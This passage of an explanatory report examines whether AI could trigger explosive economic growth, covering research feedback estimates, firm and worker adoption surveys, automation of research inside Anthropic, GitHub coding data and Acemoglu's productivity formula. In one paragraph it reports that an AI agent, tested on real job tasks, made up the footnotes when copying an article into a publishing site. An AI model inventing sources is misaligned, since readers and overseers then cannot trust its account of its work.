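Multiplying the three inputs gives a feedback strength of about 0.56. With AI, a one percent improvement in algorithms therefore leads to a further 0.56 percent, then 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 percent. Progress would still slow without more researchers or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 percent per point over the same 16 points. Total research effort also rises by less than engineers' productivity, because that effort includes computing power as well as engineers' work.

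A higher return to research could change the result in the other direction. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which algorithms and other software become ten times as efficient each year. If research effort still tripled, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent per point. The fourfold speed-up would then be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but the gains in METR's survey would not. The conclusion that the feedback is too weak therefore holds for their central values but not for every published estimate.

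They also expect the feedback to be getting stronger. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. An average over 16 points could therefore understate the gain from the latest point.

Passing the threshold might bring only a temporary spurt. If training involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI improves only one of them, even reducing that one's computing needs to zero would at most double overall efficiency. METR found a similar pattern when AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements,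 at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

### From better AI to higher output

AI research could also accelerate without a matching acceleration in economic output. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help produce other goods and services. AI learns most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and much of mathematics. Output could lag behind research if better algorithms added less and less to AI's broad capabilities.

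After research is automated, economic output will follow only if AI becomes able to do other kinds of work, firms use it for that work, and there is enough computing power and equipment to do it on a large scale. The gain in output from abundant AI labour depends on the share of production that is automated. If AI labour grew a millionfold but AI did only 5 percent of production tasks, output would double without bottlenecks, once other capital had caught up. With *GATE*'s default elasticity of substitution between tasks, about 0.61, output would rise by only about 14 percent.

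Higher output could also pay for more chips, which improve AI and allow it to do more work, raising output further. Cunningham and colleagues note that a single AI company's revenue can also fund this loop, with little effect on the wider economy at first. In Davidson and colleagues' model, such loops lead to infinite output in six years, but only because no task is a bottleneck.

If production has bottlenecks, even unlimited AI labour would not make growth explosive unless AI also took over production tasks quickly. Automating AI research first could help AI take over those tasks faster.

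## How much work AI does in 2026 and what it adds to growth

By August 2026, AI led about a quarter of the research work at Anthropic, while most American firms did not use AI. World output was still growing by about 3 percent a year. The available measures of AI's role cover firms, workers, test scores or spending, and none counts tasks the way the growth models do.

### How many firms and workers use AI

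Official surveys count how many firms use AI. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 17 to 20 percent of American firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, and 20 to 23 percent expected to be using it within six months. A firm counts as a user even if it uses AI in only one part of its business. Earlier figures aren't directly comparable because in November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about its use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

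Large firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18 percent of firms used it around the turn of the year, and that these firms accounted for 32 percent of employment. Surveys of individuals give higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) estimates that about 41 percent of people used generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of these people probably use it without their employer reporting it.

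The most detailed survey is Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026). In July 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed American adults about ten common knowledge-work tasks. A fifth said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to hand to a colleague or contractor.

People who use AI for a task rarely hand over the whole task. Among people who design software or computer systems, 57 percent use AI for that work, but only 10 percent leave all or nearly all of it to AI. For each of the other nine tasks, fewer than 7 percent of the people who do the task leave that much to AI. Record-keeping has the lowest rate of AI use, at 25 percent.

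Workers reported saving time on 37 percent of the tasks where AI helped with part of the work, and on 53 percent of those where AI did most or all of the work. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. About a third of workers who used AI said it had cut one or two hours from their tasks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026).

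### What AI can do in tests and in real jobs

Tests of AI's ability give much higher figures. OpenAI's GDPval uses realistic tasks that experts from many occupations helped design. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 had matched those experts by February 2026, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. Tests need clear, self-contained tasks so that designers can run them quickly and often, but a lot of real work isn't clear or self-contained.

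An Epoch AI researcher instead gave AI agents three tasks from the job. One agent built a working copy of the *GATE* website, but many of its growth predictions differed widely from the real model's. Another wrote an article with so many small errors that the researcher would rather have started again. A third copied a finished article into a publishing site but made up the footnotes. The researcher expected AI to have a 50% chance of succeeding at the website task by late 2027, and at the other two by mid-2028 to early 2029. Newer models have since replaced those agents, so the failures are better evidence of the gap between test results and real work in early 2026 than of what AI can do now.

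Anthropic's Economic Index report from January 2026 estimates the share of an occupation that Claude can perform, weighting each task by its importance in the job and by Claude's success rate. Claude could do large parts of some jobs, such as data entry and database design, but its success rate fell as tasks got longer.

### Automation inside Anthropic

Anthropic also measures how much of its own AI research Claude does, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "collaborates" if it does large parts of a task under close direction, and "leads" if it does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 percent, but did none of the measured work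 with full autonomy.

The automated share of Anthropic's research could be zero, 26 percent or more than 90 percent, depending on how much of a task AI must do for it to count. The ratings also come from Claude itself. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated its level of automation.

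AI's effect on research progress is easier to compare with the growth models. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, which alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. In informal polls, some employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast.

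METR's estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said this was partly to avoid giving others "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

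Human attention seems to be one reason for the gap between individual speed and overall progress. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that AI agents at Anthropic spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for people. The share of interactive sessions spent setting up and supervising AI rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that code review has become the slowest step. It describes this as an example of Amdahl's law, which holds that when one step gets faster, the slowest remaining step limits the whole process.

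### Comparing today's AI use with the thresholds

The percentages in these surveys can't be compared directly with a threshold of 13 or 30 percent. If 20 percent of firms use AI, they could be using it for half of their work or for almost none. Davidson and colleagues' 13 percent is weighted by wages and applies to research as well as production. *GATE*'s 30 percent refers to what AI is able to do, but it isn't tied to any real tasks, so test scores can't show how close AI is to reaching it.

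A rough conversion is possible for the first threshold, assuming that Epoch AI's ten tasks represent all knowledge work, that knowledge work earns half of all pay, and that AI does the whole task for 5 percent of workers and helps another 30 percent. If helping means doing a tenth of the task, AI does 8 percent of knowledge work and 4 percent of all work. If it means doing a third, the figures are 15 percent and 7.5 percent.

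On these assumptions, AI does roughly 4 to 8 percent of American work, about a third to a little over half of the 13 percent threshold. This estimate depends heavily on the guess about partial help, and workers' answers are a poor guide to how much of a task AI does. The estimate also leaves out chip research, which matters most in Davidson and colleagues' model.

Spending on AI is a rough measure of its share of the economy. In Davidson and colleagues' model, AI that did 13 percent of the tasks would earn about 8 percent of output. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of American output in early 2026, double its earlier share. Investment isn't income, and some of the hardware is used to train new models or serve foreign customers. Still, the figure suggests that AI's share is well below what the threshold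 requires.

The supply of AI labour looks like less of a constraint. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running the most advanced models at once. An agent that never stopped would work about four times as many hours as a full-time employee, so these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. But if the agents spend most of their time waiting for people, much of that capacity will add little to output.

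### From more code to more software

Software development shows how a large gain in one task can shrink before it reaches final output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared developers who had started using an AI tool with similar developers a year earlier, and measured the difference 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

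The tools were of three kinds: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write and edit code while the developer watches; and agents that work alone and return the result. The table adds up the effects of all three.

| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
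| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rise by 180 percent, but releases by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do at later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. Their results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort in the next, lower than the 0.3 in Jones and Tonetti's baseline and far below *GATE*'s 0.61. At an elasticity of 0.25, if a stage depends equally on code from the previous stage and on human effort, unlimited code alone can raise its output by only 26 percent.

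The figure for commits seems fairly reliable. Developers may adopt new tools when they are busiest, so Demirer and colleagues ran the same test on two products without AI. One had no lasting effect and the other raised commits by 23 percent, much less than the 109 percent for agents that work alongside a developer. The figure for releases is less reliable. Claude Code was the only individual agent that clearly increased releases, by 29 percent. The total also leaves out any effect of agents that work alone, because they can't publish a release themselves.

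The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in three of the four online stores that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for themselves, where AI could be helping more.

The bottleneck could also loosen. The estimated limit of 26 percent applies when human effort at each stage is fixed, but developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it. According to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer recommends smaller teams and more staff for the late stages. Better models help too. Among developers who adopted Claude Code soon after its launch, its effect on commits rose sharply when Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5.

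### Acemoglu's estimate of less than one percent

Acemoglu's 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* is the best-known case for a small effect. It relies on a standard result in economics: when a task gets slightly cheaper, productivity rises by the task's share of total costs multiplied by the percentage saved. Acemoglu first estimates how much work AI will affect within ten years. About 20 percent of tasks, weighted by pay, are exposed to AI, and firms will find it profitable to use AI for about 23 percent of those:

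*0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6 percent of tasks*

Experiments with early AI tools for writing and customer support suggested average labour savings of 27 percent. Labour makes up 57 percent of costs in the affected work, so the gain in total factor productivity is

*0.046 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.7 percent*

That is 0.07 percentage points a year over ten years. Acemoglu then lowers the estimate to a little over 0.5 percent in total, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

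Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different evidence into the same formula in *AI and Growth*, also from 2024. They estimate that AI will add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points to annual growth, with a median of 0.68. Over ten years, the median adds up to about 7 percent, ten times Acemoglu's figure. With Acemoglu's cost savings and labour share, AI would have to affect about 45 percent of tasks to produce that gain. Their comparison of AI with electrification and the computer boom of the 1990s suggests an extra 0.8 to 1.3 points a year.

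These forecasts were made when AI mostly answered questions and completed lines of code. The share of tasks in Acemoglu's calculation already looks too low. In Epoch AI's survey, the lowest rate of AI use for any task is a quarter. If AI helps with that share of knowledge work, and knowledge work earns half of all pay, then AI affects about 12.5 percent of work. Cost has also become less of an obstacle. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

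The 27 percent saving has held up better. Even in software development, the occupation where AI is most advanced, if developers produce 30 percent more releases with the same effort, each release takes 23 percent less labour. The next table keeps Acemoglu's saving and varies only the share of tasks.

| Share of tasks AI affects | Total productivity gain | Gain per year over ten years |
|---|---|---|
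| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 12.5% (rough figure for 2026) | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| 100% | 15% | 1.4% |

Acemoglu's method would not produce explosive growth even if AI affected every task. The threshold models produce much higher growth because they drop three of his assumptions. He fixes the share of tasks that AI affects for the decade, while in *GATE* that share rises with investment. He also assumes that the cost saving happens only once, so a task that AI makes 27 percent cheaper never gets cheaper again. Finally, he assumes that higher output doesn't lead to more AI labour or faster research.

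The feedback alone makes a considerable difference. In the simplified version of Davidson and colleagues' model, long-run growth would rise from 3 to 4.4 percent a year if AI did all the work in 4.6 percent of tasks in every sector. If AI did only 27 percent of the work in those tasks, to match Acemoglu's saving, growth would rise to 3.3 percent. That increase of 0.3 percentage points is about four times his yearly gain, and it would last indefinitely. The comparison favours the threshold model, though, because it assumes that AI helps chip researchers as much as anyone else and that no task is a bottleneck.

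The best method for the next ten years depends mainly on how the saving in each task changes. If AI keeps helping people who are in charge of the task, savings of 20 or 30 percent are plausible and Acemoglu's formula works well. Once AI can do a task alone, the labour cost may fall by 90 percent or more, and firms can do more work without hiring anyone. Very few of the workers in Epoch AI's survey had reached that point in July 2026.

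### Signs of an approaching acceleration

American output grew by roughly 2 to 3 percent each year from 2023 to 2025, and output per hour worked grew by a little over 2 percent a year on average. Official statistics may slightly understate this growth. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has them made abroad, and Epoch AI calculates that the statistics miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the United States. Correcting for this would add about 0.3 percentage points to American growth. The gap could reach 2 points by 2028, enough to hide a good part of an early acceleration.

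Nordhaus looked for signs of explosive growth in his 2021 paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* In his model, growth explodes if computers and software can easily replace other inputs. As they get cheaper, firms buy so much of them that their share of income rises, and output depends more and more on inputs that investment can supply. Before the explosion, productivity should grow faster, capital should grow faster than output, computers and software should make up more of the capital stock, and capital's share of income should climb toward 100 percent. Nordhaus found that the data failed most of these tests, and that the trends in the predicted direction were too slow to bring an explosion within decades.

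More recent figures are mixed. In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of American business income rose by only 7 percentage points between 1950 and 2023. At that pace, it would take about 600 years to reach 100 percent. The share going to computers has fallen, the opposite of what Nordhaus's mechanism requires. But investment in AI infrastructure has recently doubled relative to output while the price of AI performance has fallen rapidly. If that continues, and the investment earns a matching income, computers' share would start to rise as the mechanism requires.

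However, the capital share could be a poor warning sign of explosive growth. At Davidson and colleagues' 13 percent threshold, capital and AI together receive about 48 percent of income instead of 40. The capital share in American private business has risen by about as much since 1950 without growth accelerating. If bottlenecks are strong, people doing the scarce remaining tasks could keep most of the income while output grew quickly.

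Investment might be a better early sign, because in *GATE* it surges before AI does much work. In the default simulation, 24 percent of output goes to AI in the first year. Investment in American AI infrastructure would have to rise about 17-fold relative to output to match that.
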